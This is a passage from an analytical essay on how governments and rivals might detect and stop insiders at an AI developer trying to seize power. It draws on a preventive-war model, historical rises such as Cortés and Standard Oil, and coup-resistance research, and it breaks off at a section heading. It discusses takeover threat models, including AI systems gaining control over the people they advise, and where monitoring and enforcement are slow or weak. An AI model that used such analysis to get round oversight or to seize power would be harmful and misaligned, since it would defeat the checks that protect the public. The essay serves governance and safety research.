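In the example, *q* is a fixed number, like the share of people with a disease, but in the full model the riser chooses it in response to what opponents are likely to see and do. Potential insiders who knew that warnings were reliable might therefore never start. The example also depends heavily on the intervention working. If it stopped the insiders only half the time, acting would be worthwhile only above 10 per cent, and opponents would wait in both cases.

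### Iraq as a test

Debs and Monteiro illustrate their theory with the American-led invasion of Iraq in March 2003. On their account, the US administration feared that nuclear weapons would make it impossible to remove Saddam Hussein by force, and expected to lose little in a war against a non-nuclear Iraq. The attacks of 11 September 2001 then made it less confident that its intelligence agencies would detect a threat in time. Saddam agreed to let United Nations inspectors return in September 2002, but their findings were ambiguous. After invading, the United States found no weapons of mass destruction and no consistent programme to build them.

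The political scientist David Lake objects, in a reply on the blog Duck of Minerva, that everyone in the administration was "absolutely convinced" that Iraq was developing such weapons, and that the administration never seriously estimated what governing the country would cost. If he is right, mistaken certainty caused the war, and better inspections might have achieved little because nobody in charge was weighing the evidence. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq* (2023) describes a continuing dispute among scholars over whether fears about security explain the war. The case shows that a powerful state can attack over weapons that do not exist, but it is weak evidence for Debs and Monteiro's explanation of the attack.

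Lake's other objection may matter more for AI. Saddam had no weapons to hide, yet he deliberately kept everyone unsure for years, which Lake thinks was to deter Iran and his own restive Shia majority. A developer whose insiders are not seeking power likewise has audiences other than the government. It keeps its newest model secret from rivals and thieves, and may let investors believe that it is further ahead than it is. To outsiders, this looks much like what dangerous insiders would do.

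Saddam apparently did open up to inspectors near the end. Spaniel argues that he changed course in February 2003, after 100,000 American troops in Kuwait had convinced him that the threat was real. Hans Blix, who led the inspectors, later wrote that they had not been denied access. The invasion went ahead the next month. Debs and Monteiro answer that Blix's reports at the time were much less clear. They add that even if Iraq had proved its innocence that March, Washington would not have known whether it would catch the next attempt. Officials could respond in the same way to a developer that first admits inspectors in the middle of a scandal.

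### Where insiders differ from a state

A home government can inspect or seize a firm without a war, and if the firm turns out to be innocent it can apologise and pay damages. In the model this means a low *C*, which makes the threat to intervene more believable but also produces more mistakes. Debs and Monteiro find that states are more likely to attack others that are not arming when preventive war is more effective, and a lower *C* has the same effect. If *C* falls from 20 to 10 in the top row of the table, the riser invests 32 per cent of the time instead of 59, but the share of attacks that hit an innocent target rises from 38 to 64 per cent. That share is tolerable if the attack is an audit, but much less so if it is a seizure that ruins the company.

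A government can do better still by inspecting firms before it decides whether to intervene. In the 7 per cent case above, waiting leads to an average loss, for each silent firm, of 7 per cent of the feared loss, and intervening against every silent firm leads to a loss of 5 per cent. Suppose that an inspection always finds the truth and adds a loss of half a per cent. Inspecting every silent firm and intervening only against the guilty would then bring the average loss to about 0.9 per cent. In Debs and Monteiro's model, the opponent cannot inspect after it receives its signal. Foreign governments mostly cannot inspect either, which is one reason some proposals would have them deter dangerous AI projects by threatening sabotage.

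The riser's lower costs make deterrence harder in the AI case. A state that wants a bomb has to pay for reactors and enrichment plants, so *k* is large. Insiders at an AI developer can misuse a model that the company has already paid for, so their *k* is smaller. If *k* is 1 instead of 10 and *G* is still 40, deterrence requires a 97.5 per cent chance of a warning, and hardly any monitoring is that good.

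Punishment can make up for some of this. In the basic model, a riser whose opponent catches it loses only what it invested, but a court can send a person to prison. If the insiders lose a further *F* when someone catches them in time, they hold back as long as

(1 − *s*)*G* ≤ *k* + *sF*.

With *k* at 1 and an 80 per cent chance of a warning, a punishment of about 9 is enough to deter the insiders. With a 30 per cent chance, it has to be 90, more than twice what success is worth to them. Because the punishment needed rises so steeply as a warning becomes less likely, long prison sentences are a poor substitute for knowing what goes on inside the firm.

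Even a high chance of punishment may deter insiders less than it would deter a state. A government has a population to protect and usually many people who can argue against a gamble. Three executives who trust each other have neither, and they may expect to control the prosecutors if they succeed. Some may also sincerely believe that the world needs them in charge, and value success so highly that no penalty would outweigh it.

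The model differs from reality most seriously in its timing. In the model, any warning reaches the opponent before the new power arrives. In reality, a warning can come after the insiders have already copied the model, compromised a military network or made themselves indispensable. Only warnings that leave enough time to respond should count towards *s*. If a government would eventually learn of 80 per cent of attempts, but only half of those in time, *s* is 40 per cent. The chance of danger when no warning has come is then about 6 per cent instead of 2, which is enough for opponents in the example to act on suspicion. Disclosures of AI incidents give some indication of how long the delays are.

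The opponent in Debs and Monteiro's model is also a single actor with no internal disagreement. It has no allies to persuade, and none of its officials secretly work with the riser. The model therefore cannot show whether real opponents would agree to act.

### Why honest developers gain from inspection

An honest developer has good reason to want outsiders to be able to check on it. In the worked example, the 900 innocent firms face intervention when the chance of a warning is 30 per cent, but not when it is 80 per cent. The firms behave identically in both cases, but the absence of a warning is stronger evidence of their innocence when a warning is more likely.

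Strictly, the riser in Debs and Monteiro's model gains nothing from this, because the opponent makes all the offers and keeps everything the two save by avoiding war. A company that escapes a raid does gain, because it also keeps its customers, staff and reputation.

Inspections may also help by making a secret attempt harder. Spaniel points out that the likeliest places to build a weapon are also the cheapest, and inspectors rule those out. Within an AI developer, tamper-proof logs and a rule that two people must approve sensitive uses of a model would make a secret attempt harder because the insiders would need more accomplices. Spaniel also shows that the riser itself can benefit when arming costs more. If arming is cheap, an opponent would have to pay so much to prevent it that the opponent would rather fight. A higher cost reduces the payment needed, so both sides prefer a deal. A government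 might offer a developer contracts or lighter regulation in return for permanent access by inspectors.

Fearon describes a related option in which a rising state gives away or limits some of its new strength to avoid an attack. In classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory sometimes let their neighbours make compensating gains. A developer could do this by giving a government agency or an independent laboratory access to its unreleased models as soon as its own staff have it.

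The people who decide whether to admit inspectors may be the insiders whom the inspectors would be looking for. If honest firms generally accepted inspection, a refusal would be evidence of danger. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 developers are honest and 100 are dangerous, and that nine in ten of the honest ones accept inspection while all the dangerous ones refuse. The refusers would then be 90 honest firms and 100 dangerous ones, so a refusal would raise the chance that a developer is dangerous from 10 per cent to about 53 per cent. But if most honest firms also refuse, to protect their trade secrets, a refusal is almost no evidence of danger, and the insiders can refuse without arousing suspicion.

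## How long it took to limit companies and groups that rose fast

Debs and Monteiro's model leaves out the time opponents take to notice a rise, agree on a response and carry it out. Historians can often work out how long these steps took in real cases. The four cases are a band of adventurers, two companies and a government with a new weapon. The table shows when others could see each rise, when some of them organised against it, and when they first imposed a real limit, meaning one that stopped the riser from doing something it wanted.

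| Case | Rise visible | Opposition organised | First real limit | Delay from visibility to limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés in Mexico | April 1519 | September 1519, by Tlaxcala | June 1520, expulsion from the Aztec capital | 14 months, but he was back within a year |
| East India Company | June 1757 | 1764 in India, 1766–67 in London | 1773, Regulating Act | 16 years (27 to firm control, 101 to the end of its rule) |
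| Standard Oil | February 1872 | February 1872, by oil producers | May 1911, break-up | 39 years |
| American atomic monopoly | August 1945 | August 1945, by the Soviet Union | August 1949, first Soviet test | 4 years |

Some of these dates depend on judgement. Standard Oil's delay would be 41 years if counted from the company's founding in 1870, or 20 years if counted only to an 1892 court ruling that the company got around. Soviet spies knew about the American bomb well before August 1945.

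### Cortés in Mexico

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. His expedition was illegal, and the Aztec empire he meant to conquer had several million inhabitants. He and his allies captured its capital, Tenochtitlan, 28 months after he landed.

In a 2020 essay for the research group AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo compares Cortés with Francisco Pizarro, who conquered Peru, and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. He concludes that a small force can occasionally take over a large region with only a modest advantage. Steel armour, horses and gunpowder helped, but local warriors could still kill a man in armour, and gunpowder was scarce. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. He guesses that the invaders were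 also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had more experience of conquest. All three commanders found local people with a grievance and fought beside them.

Kokotajlo writes mainly about AI systems that seize power for themselves. He imagines a conflict between two groups of humans, one of which has AI advisers and gradually comes under their control. The argument applies at least as well to human insiders, who already have money, citizenship and friends in government.

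The best chance to stop Cortés came early, in September 1519, when he entered Tlaxcala, a confederacy that had resisted the Aztecs for decades. Its army attacked him repeatedly, and the anthropologist Ross Hassig judges in *Xicotencatl* that the Tlaxcaltecs were winning. They had killed over 45 Spaniards, and Cortés had about 250 men left, not all of them fit, and ten wounded horses. Then Tlaxcala's rulers told their general to stop fighting, and on 23 September they let the Spaniards in as allies.

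Hassig gives several reasons for this. Tlaxcala's losses were heavy, and it was surrounded by enemies after the nearby city of Cholollan went over to the Aztecs. Spanish weapons were good at breaking up enemy formations, so even a few Spaniards would be valuable to a large native army. The rulers were also competing with each other, and victory would have strengthened the general, Xicotencatl the Younger, at the expense of Maxixcatl, one of the rulers. When the general ignored the order to stop fighting, Maxixcatl's troops withdrew and left him too weak to continue.

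Tlaxcala noticed the Spaniards, organised in time and had an army that could beat them. But its rulers thought the Aztecs were the greater threat, so they allied with Cortés against the Aztecs. In *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), the archaeologist David Carballo explains why this looked sensible. Aztec rulers taxed the cities they defeated but did not try to run their politics or religion, and Cortés's allies did not expect the direct rule that Spain later imposed. A ministry that brought in a developer's insiders to win a quarrel with another ministry might likewise expect them to remain contractors afterwards.

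Cortés's superiors also tried to stop him. In the spring of 1520 the governor of Cuba sent Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest him with a force twice the size of Cortés's. Cortés surprised and defeated Narváez, and the surviving soldiers joined Cortés's army because they could do better with him. This was the nearest thing to enforcement by a home government, and it left Cortés stronger than before.

The Aztecs finally drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan on 30 June 1520. Hassig puts his losses at more than 865 Spaniards and 1,000 Tlaxcaltecs. The survivors fled to Tlaxcala, whose rulers could perhaps have destroyed them but instead renewed the alliance on terms more favourable to Tlaxcala, including lordship over three neighbouring cities. Kokotajlo estimates that Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors for the final assault in May 1521. Many of these allies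 left when the Aztecs won a battle that June, so their loyalty evidently depended on who seemed to be winning.

Some readers of Kokotajlo's essay objected that disease explains the conquest better. Smallpox came with Narváez's expedition and reached Tenochtitlan in September or October 1520, according to *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (McCaa, 1995). It therefore cannot explain Tlaxcala's change of mind a year earlier, but it may well explain why the Aztecs could not build on their victory. Cuitlahuac, the ruler who had driven the Spaniards out, died of it after eighty days on the throne, and his young successor had no time to force the subject towns to obey again. Smallpox also killed rulers who had sided with Cortés, and he chose their replacements, which must have strengthened his control over the alliance.

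Historians disagree about how many people died. Francis Brooks calls the epidemic mild, like those in Europe at the time. McCaa re-examined Brooks's sources and concluded that it killed a far larger share of the population than European outbreaks did, though less than half.

Kokotajlo replies that disease helped mainly by causing chaos that the Spanish could exploit, and that Albuquerque succeeded without help from disease. But Albuquerque wanted ports, not whole empires, so his success is weaker evidence. The conquests by Cortés and Pizarro are also not independent cases. The blogger Matt Lakeman recounts in *Conquest of the Incas* that Pizarro planned to use Cortés's conquest as a model, while the Incas had apparently heard nothing about it.

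The historian Matthew Restall doubts that Cortés was especially cunning. In HistoryNet's summary, Restall sees him as a mediocre captain who survived a civil war among indigenous peoples. If Restall is right, Kokotajlo's explanation is weaker but his conclusion is more worrying, because a group that is not brilliant could still end up in charge if stronger parties each believe they are using it.

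### The East India Company

The East India Company was a trading firm with a royal charter and a monopoly on English trade with Asia. In June 1757, at Plassey in Bengal, its officer Robert Clive defeated the local ruler with about 3,000 soldiers, most of them Indian. The ruler's army was many times larger, but one of his commanders, Mir Jafar, had made a secret deal with Clive and held his troops back. The Company put Mir Jafar on the throne, and eight years later it gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes. It spent much of the money on more soldiers.

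Indian rulers did combine against the East India Company. In 1764 a deposed ruler of Bengal, the ruler of neighbouring Awadh and the Mughal emperor fought the Company together at Buxar and lost. In 1780 three of the strongest powers in India, the Marathas, Mysore and Hyderabad, formed a more dangerous coalition. The Company persuaded Hyderabad to stand aside and made a separate peace with the Marathas in 1782, which left Mysore to fight alone. By the early nineteenth century the Company had an army of about 200,000 men, and hardly any Indian state could resist it.

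News of all this took around six months to reach the British Parliament by ship, and Parliament then took much longer to act. Many of its members owned Company shares. The first serious inquiry ended in 1767 with the Company agreeing to pay the government £400,000 a year, which gave ministers a stake in the Company's conquests.

Parliament imposed a real limit on the East India Company only when the Company ran out of money. In 1772, after a famine in Bengal and a banking crisis in Europe, the directors had to ask the government for a loan. Parliament lent the Company £1.4 million and passed the Regulating Act of 1773, which set up a governor-general and council in Calcutta and made the directors show ministers their letters from India. This worked badly, partly because the council could outvote the governor-general and spent years quarrelling with him. In 1783 the government of Charles James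 Fox and Lord North proposed to put the Company under commissioners chosen by Parliament, but the king had the bill defeated in the House of Lords and dismissed the government.

Pitt's India Act of 1784 finally gave ministers firm control of the Company, through a board that could direct its civil and military policy. The act also declared that conquest in India was repugnant to the wishes of the nation. The Company still conquered Mysore, most of the Maratha lands and Punjab, often with the approval of the ministers supervising it. It lost its remaining trading rights in 1833, and the Crown took over its government of India in 1858, after a great rebellion.

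Parliament could tolerate a delay of 16 or even 27 years because the Company never threatened to rule Britain. But the rulers of Bengal had lost their independence within eight years of Plassey, and the acts of 1773 and 1784 did not restore it. The limits therefore came in time for Parliament but too late for Bengal's rulers. If insiders at an AI developer first gained power over a foreign country, their own government might be slow to object for much the same reasons, and might prefer to take over their gains.

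### Standard Oil

John D. Rockefeller and his partners founded Standard Oil in Ohio in 1870, when they had roughly a tenth of American refining. In February 1872, news leaked of a scheme called the South Improvement Company, under which railways would charge Standard and a few other refiners less than everyone else and pay them part of what their competitors were charged. Oil producers in Pennsylvania stopped selling to the refiners involved. Within weeks the railways gave in, and the state legislature revoked the company's charter.

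The producers noticed the scheme, agreed on a response and acted in under two months, but they were still too late to stop the purchases that made Standard dominant. Before the scheme collapsed, Rockefeller had bought 22 of his 26 competitors in Cleveland, many of whom feared that it would ruin them if they held out. He kept the refineries, and by about 1880 Standard controlled some 90 per cent of American refining. An AI developer that lost the use of a model after a scandal could similarly keep the contracts, data or access it had already used the model to obtain.

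Standard's opponents then had no government that could act against the whole business, because it operated across many states and each state could act only against the part within its jurisdiction. In 1890 Congress passed the Sherman Act, which banned combinations that restrained trade between states. Two years later the Ohio Supreme Court, acting under state law, ordered Standard's Ohio company to leave the trust through which Rockefeller and his partners ran the whole business. The owners reorganised in New Jersey, which allowed one corporation to hold shares in others, and carried on much as before.

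The federal government sued Standard Oil in November 1906, after the journalist Ida Tarbell's history of the company had made it notorious. The Supreme Court ordered its break-up in May 1911. Opponents had spent 18 of the 39 years since 1872 getting a federal antitrust law, 16 waiting for a government willing to use it against Standard, and less than five on the lawsuit. Current antitrust inquiries into AI developers at least begin with the law already in place.

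The same law could work much faster. In November 1901 J. P. Morgan and other financiers formed the Northern Securities Company to bring competing railways under one owner. The government sued within four months, and in March 1904, 28 months after the company was formed, the Supreme Court upheld an order against it. That is fast for a lawsuit, but it would still be too slow if a developer's insiders needed only 18 months to gain power.

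The break-up also did little to weaken Standard's owners. Shareholders received shares in each successor company, and Rockefeller became richer as their prices rose. By the time of the break-up, new competitors, helped by oil discoveries in Texas and elsewhere, had already cut Standard's share of refining to about two thirds, so the court was only partly responsible for limiting the company.

### Why Parliament and the courts prevailed

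Each firm depended on the state that limited it. The East India Company owed its monopoly to a charter that Parliament had to renew, and it needed the Royal Navy and regular British regiments in its wars. Its directors and most of its shareholders lived in Britain, where the courts could act against them. The Company's own army was thousands of miles away and no use against Parliament.

Standard Oil had no army. A corporation exists because the law recognises it, and Rockefeller's ownership of a refinery mattered only as long as banks, buyers and judges accepted it. When the Supreme Court ordered the company to break up, its executives complied. They could keep their fortunes by obeying and were unlikely to win a fight with the federal government.

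AI developers depend on their home governments in much the same way today. This is probably the best reason for optimism in the four cases, since a government with that kind of hold over a company can act very slowly and still win. But the hold lasts only while the insiders need what the law provides and officials carry out orders against them, so a legislature that again took 16 years might lose its hold before it acted.

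Parliament and the courts could also rely on public facts. Newspapers reported the Company's conquests, and Standard's refineries were easy to see, though some of its deals with railways were secret. Noticing each firm's rise accounted for very little of the delay in limiting it, so both cases are a poor guide to how long it would take to limit a rise that insiders hide.

### The American atomic monopoly

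The United States used atomic bombs against Japan in August 1945, when no other country had one. The Soviet Union already had spies in the American project and a small programme of its own. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin set up a special committee under his secret police chief, Lavrenti Beria, to build a bomb as fast as possible. The Soviet Union took four years to get a bomb, and it spent almost all of that time building it rather than noticing the threat or agreeing on a response.

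Stalin had good reasons to choose internal balancing. No combination of allies could have given him a bomb, and he had no way to hold the Americans to a promise not to use theirs. Espionage sped up his programme. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, passed on the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet device largely copied it. Soviet agents also approached the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, and Beria reported this to Stalin. The Wilson Center's *Cold War International History Project Bulletin* (1994) examines the episode. Rivals of an AI developer could likewise respond faster by stealing a model instead of training one.

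The United States offered to give up its monopoly on atomic bombs. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how scientists and officials developed the idea before the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, and the United States would give up its bombs once the authority was working.

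The order of these steps was a large part of the problem, because each side wanted the other to take the first serious risk. The plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, so the Soviet Union would have revealed its secrets while the Americans still had their bombs and could abandon the process without losing much. The Soviet counter-proposal reversed the order. It would have required the destruction of all atomic weapons within three months and left each country to punish violations under its own laws.

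The United States and the Soviet Union also disagreed about punishment. Baruch insisted on "immediate and certain" penalties that no member of the Security Council could veto, according to OSTI's *International Control*, part of a US government history of the atomic project. The Soviet Union insisted on keeping its veto, as Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* records. Zaidi and Dafoe think this veto was probably worthless, because the only real sanction against a great power would have been a threat of war.

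The UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. Carnegie Endowment (2005) attributes the failure to Stalin's refusal to accept limits on Soviet sovereignty when he was close to having a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan would have failed for other reasons too, because mistrust had been growing since early 1945 and by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. Neither government slowed its own programme during the talks.

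The United States might have used its nuclear monopoly to stop the Soviet programme by force. A few people wanted it to consider this, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who suggested threatening war to make the Soviet Union accept international control. But a preventive war would have been extremely damaging. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe. American planners did not know where all the important Soviet facilities were, and many officials and voters would have thought an unprovoked attack indefensible.

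A quick American victory was also least likely when the Soviet programme was furthest from success, because the United States then had few bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe put the American stockpile at fewer than 20 in 1947 and more than 100 in 1949, by which time the Soviet Union was ready to test.

The Americans also thought they had more time. In September 1944, the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant warned that other countries could catch up within four years, which was about right. Yet the Soviet test in August 1949 surprised most American intelligence and military planners. Only weeks earlier, the CIA had considered mid-1953 the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb.

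This is the most encouraging of the four cases for anyone who expects rivals to catch up, but it depended on the leading country's restraint. The Soviet Union had four years to build its own bomb because the United States chose not to use its advantage to prevent a rival, and using the bomb that way would probably have caused a catastrophe. Insiders who wanted power would have less reason for restraint, and an AI system that could disable a competitor's computers would stop a rival with much less harm than an atomic bomb.

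Catching up was also more clearly defined for nuclear weapons than it would be for AI. Once a country can reliably retaliate after an attack, extra warheads add little, whereas Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which further AI capability stops being useful. One successful test in 1949 ended the US nuclear monopoly, although it did not make the Soviet Union equal to a country with more than 100 bombs. In AI, a follower that reached the leader's position of four years earlier might gain very little protection.

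### What four cases cannot show

The four delays average about 15 years, but that average is meaningless because the cases differ too much in period, in what the rising company or group threatened, and in who was trying to stop it. The cases were also all chosen because the company or group rose far enough to become famous, which makes opponents look slower than they usually are.

Cases taken from history books can make opposition look slower and less successful than it was, because historians write more about the groups that opponents failed to stop early. If opponents stopped 90 of 100 fast-rising groups within a year and historians wrote books only about the other ten, anyone who picked four cases from those books would find slow or failed opposition in all four. The statistical studies of balancing between states have less of this bias because they cover whole periods rather than selected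 cases, but they do not include companies or small groups.

Some forgotten failures are easy to find, such as the South Improvement Company, which would be even more obscure if Standard Oil had not profited from it. Kokotajlo denies that the conquistadors had many failures for every success, but in 1517, two years before Cortés landed, Maya fighters drove off the expedition of Francisco Hernández de Córdoba, who died of his wounds. Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four of them reached Mexico alive. Cortés and Rockefeller alone can't show how often such attempts failed. A proper test would take every Spanish expedition of the period, or every American company that tried to monopolise an industry, and count how many lasted more than a year.

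The cases are better evidence about how opposition succeeds or fails than about how often it does. Zaidi and Dafoe recommend using the atomic case this way. They treat it as a single observation whose outcome one large shock might have changed, and pay more attention to how people formed their beliefs and made decisions. Tlaxcala's alliance with Cortés shows that opponents with a working army can misjudge whom to fight, however often this happens.

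There may also be a bias in the other direction. People who win completely have much influence over the record of how they won. Hassig points out that the only first-hand accounts of Xicotencatl's resistance are Spanish, and that most were written years later. Historians are even less likely to know about a group that gained power in secret and kept the secret.

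## How coups are resisted and what an AI workforce would change

A *coup* is an illegal attempt by soldiers or officials to remove their own country's leader. If insiders at an AI developer tried to take over a government, coups would be a closer precedent than wars or monopolies, because resistance would have to come from inside the country, perhaps within hours. The evidence on coups is also less biased toward famous cases, because political scientists have listed failed coups as well as successful ones.

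### What the counts include

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, compiled the list most researchers now use. They still update it, most recently for an attempt in Niger in August 2026, and have announced substantial revisions. They count a coup attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The Soviet officials who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 held power for three days, so their attempt counts as a failure. According to Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, 235 of the list's 475 attempts between 1950 and 2017 succeeded, just under half. The other lists they compare give success rates between 40 and 51 per cent.

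A success rate near one half doesn't mean that the next attempt has an even chance. Capozza (2026) argues in *When Coups Win* that plotters move as soon as their prospects justify the risk of execution, so the success rate reflects how much risk they will accept and is a poor measure of how vulnerable governments are. If a government becomes harder to overthrow, plotters wait for a better moment, and the rate stays near one half while attempts become rarer. Attempts have become much rarer, falling from about eight a year in the second half of the twentieth century (423 in total) to three a year from 2000 to 2017 (54 in total), according to Albrecht and colleagues' list. By the same reasoning, AI that made coups easier might at first lead to more attempts without changing the share that succeed.

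Powell and Thyne leave out plots that never became open attempts, partly because governments invent plots to justify repression. This is sensible, but it means that real conspiracies quietly broken up by the security services do not count as failures. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* uses wider definitions and lists 443 successful coups, 352 failed attempts and 205 conspiracies between 1945 and 2023. Counting the conspiracies as failures lowers the success rate from 56 to 44 per cent, so a good deal of resistance happens before any open attempt.

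They also exclude *self-coups*, in which a sitting leader illegally takes more power, and any attempt by people outside the state. Insiders at a developer who worked with the president would therefore not be on the list, nor would executives who acted without any officials.

### Officers join the side they expect to win

The political scientist Naunihal Singh studied coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and interviewed people involved in several of them in Ghana. He thinks a coup is a *coordination game*, a situation in which each person "has an incentive to do what others are doing", as quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*. In his book *Seizing Power*, he rejects the idea that a coup is like a battle, which the stronger side wins, or like an election, which the more popular side wins.

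Suppose ten commanders control the army around a capital, any side with six of them will win, and each wants above all to be on the winning side. All ten will stay loyal to the government if each believes the other nine are loyal, but all ten will join the plotters if each believes the other nine have joined, even if every one of them dislikes the plotters. The number of soldiers and the government's popularity are the same in both cases.

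Plotters therefore try to make success look certain before it is. They seize a broadcasting station early and announce that the army is already with them. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to Sutton's (2016) review of *Seizing Power*. Most of the Ghanaian officers told Singh that their own politics had little to do with which side they backed. They did not want to sacrifice their soldiers in a lost cause, which also helps explain why most coups involve little bloodshed.

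Singh sorts plotters into three groups: generals, the majors and colonels who command fighting units, and everyone from captain down. He finds that the chance of success rises with rank, because officers are more likely to believe a general who claims the army supports him. Albrecht and colleagues sort plotters by political position. Officers who already belonged to the ruling elite, such as defence ministers and chiefs of staff, succeeded in 76.4 per cent of their attempts, while political outsiders succeeded in 29 per cent.

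Sutton says senior officers may simply command more force. Capozza disagrees because, in his account, the actors with the least firepower succeed most often. On either view, executives at an AI developer who wanted to take over a government would start in a weak position, because soldiers are not used to obeying them. A defence minister on their side could make a great difference.

Critics have found coups that fit Singh's theory less well. In Turkey in July 2016, plotters seized the state broadcaster and announced that they had taken power, but they still lost. President Erdoğan spoke to the nation through a mobile phone, all the main opposition parties denounced the coup, and crowds surrounded the tanks. In *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, Orbach (2017) concludes that the plotters did what Singh would have recommended and that Singh was wrong to dismiss street protests.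 The Bangkok Post's *Turkey unlikely victim of unlikely coup* argues instead that they skipped important steps, since successful plotters usually begin with a massive show of force and a public statement by senior officials.

Orbach also discusses a failed coup in Japan in February 1936, when junior officers occupied much of central Tokyo. Some undecided officers were beginning to think the rebels would win. Then the emperor ordered the army to put down the revolt and threatened to lead the Imperial Guard against the rebels himself. Orbach takes this as evidence that ideology matters, and it clearly did here, because officers who believed the emperor was divine could hardly defy him. But each officer also knew from the order what all the others would do, so the case fits Singh's theory better than Orbach allows.

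Beth Rabinowitz raises a harder objection in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*. In a 1967 coup in Ghana, the plotters controlled the message and senior officers were too uncertain to oppose them, but some loyal mid-ranking officers then arrested the plotters. Loyalty seems to have mattered more in that case than beliefs about who was winning.

The lesson for resisting insiders from both Singh and his critics is that someone officers trust should refuse publicly while the officers are still undecided.

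### Rival forces and their price

Rulers who fear their own army often build a separate armed force outside its chain of command. Erica De Bruin calls this *counterbalancing* in *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), and studies it using data on presidential guards, militarised police and militias in 110 countries between 1960 and 2010. She finds that coups are more likely to fail where such forces exist. A general who has persuaded the whole army still has to persuade or defeat a guard that answers to somebody else and whose members may lose everything if the ruler falls.

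But she does not find that counterbalancing deters coup attempts, and creating a new force makes an attempt more likely in the following year. Regular soldiers resent losing money and status to the newcomers, and may attempt a coup before the new force is ready. In Ghana, Kwame Nkrumah built up a presidential guard with Soviet help. The officers who overthrew him in 1966 resented the guard, among other grievances. It fought back at his residence but surrendered within hours.

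Armed resistance to a coup also raises the risk of civil war. In Singh's account, officers give up when they see they are losing, because they would rather not fight their own army. But a guard with its own commanders, weapons and reasons to fear the plotters may keep fighting. De Bruin's evidence supports having several independent forces if the main aim is to stop coups from succeeding, but these forces also make it more likely that a coup attempt will turn into a much bloodier conflict.

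### When the public refuses

Civilians can resist by withdrawing the work and obedience that a new ruler needs. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to bring down a government, end an occupation or secede. About 53 per cent of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones.

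They argue that more people can join a nonviolent campaign, including the old, the cautious and those with children. A large crowd is likely to include relatives and friends of the police and soldiers facing it, which makes orders to shoot harder to give and to obey. A ruler falls when enough of the people who carry out his decisions stop doing so, for example when workers stop the railways and civil servants deliberately lose paperwork.

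Campaigns have since become much less successful, even though nobody could yet replace a workforce with AI. Chenoweth reported in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) that fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent campaigns since 2010 had succeeded, and only 8 per cent of violent ones. Recent campaigns have been smaller on average, and have relied more on street demonstrations and less on strikes, which hurt a government more. Governments have also learned to infiltrate movements and provoke them into violence.

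The campaigns in these figures are not a random sample of crises either. People may avoid starting a nonviolent campaign where they expect a massacre, which would make nonviolence look more effective than it is. The typical campaign also lasts for years, whereas most coups are over in days. Chenoweth and Stephan's figures would be fairly encouraging if a seizure of power could still be reversed after two or three years, but they are weak evidence about whether a crowd can stop one on the first night.

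### Six hours in Seoul

South Koreans stopped a coup attempt on its first night. On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol, whose party held a minority of seats in the National Assembly, declared martial law without warning. The constitution obliges a president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members demand it, so stopping him depended on whether 151 members could reach the chamber and vote.

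| Approximate time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10:27 pm | Yoon declares martial law at the end of a live television address. |
| 10:50 pm | The leader of Yoon's own party publicly opposes him. Police begin to block the Assembly's gates, and the opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, broadcasts from his car and asks citizens to go there. |
| 11:00 pm | A military decree takes effect that bans all political activity and puts the media under military control. Members who cannot get through the gates, including the Speaker and Lee, climb over the fence. |
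| 11:50 pm | Helicopters land special forces in the grounds. |
| 12:30 am | Soldiers break windows to get into the main building. Staff hold them back with furniture and fire extinguishers. |
| 12:48 am | The Speaker opens the session. |
| 1:01 am | All 190 members present vote to demand an end to martial law, and soldiers soon begin to leave. |
| 4:30 am | The cabinet lifts martial law, shortly after Yoon announces that he will comply. |

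The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December, at the second attempt, and the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025.

The president's opponents took 154 minutes to get from the declaration to the vote. They didn't need to detect the seizure, because the president had announced it on television, and they needed very little time to agree on a response, because the constitution already prescribed one. Few countries have a rule that clear, and South Koreans over fifty could remember soldiers killing protesters under martial law in Gwangju in 1980.

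They also had help from the people who were supposed to stop them. According to later testimony, officers who controlled the airspace over the capital delayed the helicopters for about 40 minutes because nobody would tell them the purpose of the flight. The commander of the special forces testified that Yoon ordered him to have members dragged out of the chamber and that he did not carry out the order. Yoon denied giving it. A colonel told reinforcements to wait on the far side of a bridge. The soldiers inside the building had the weapons to clear it but mostly avoided using them.

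The troops landed a little over 70 minutes before the vote. Without the delay in the air, they would have landed nearly two hours before it, while many members were still outside. The vote could easily have fallen a few dozen members short, and officers who had been stalling would then have had to decide whether the president was going to win.

Singh would expect a president backed by his generals to be in a strong position. But Yoon's own party leader opposed him within half an hour, television stations kept broadcasting, and crowds gathered in plain view, so nobody had much reason to think he was certain to succeed. Civilians mattered, as Orbach found in Turkey, at least partly because they affected what soldiers were willing to do. Singh allows for this, since he says civilians count only if they can influence officers.

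### What AI could remove from this

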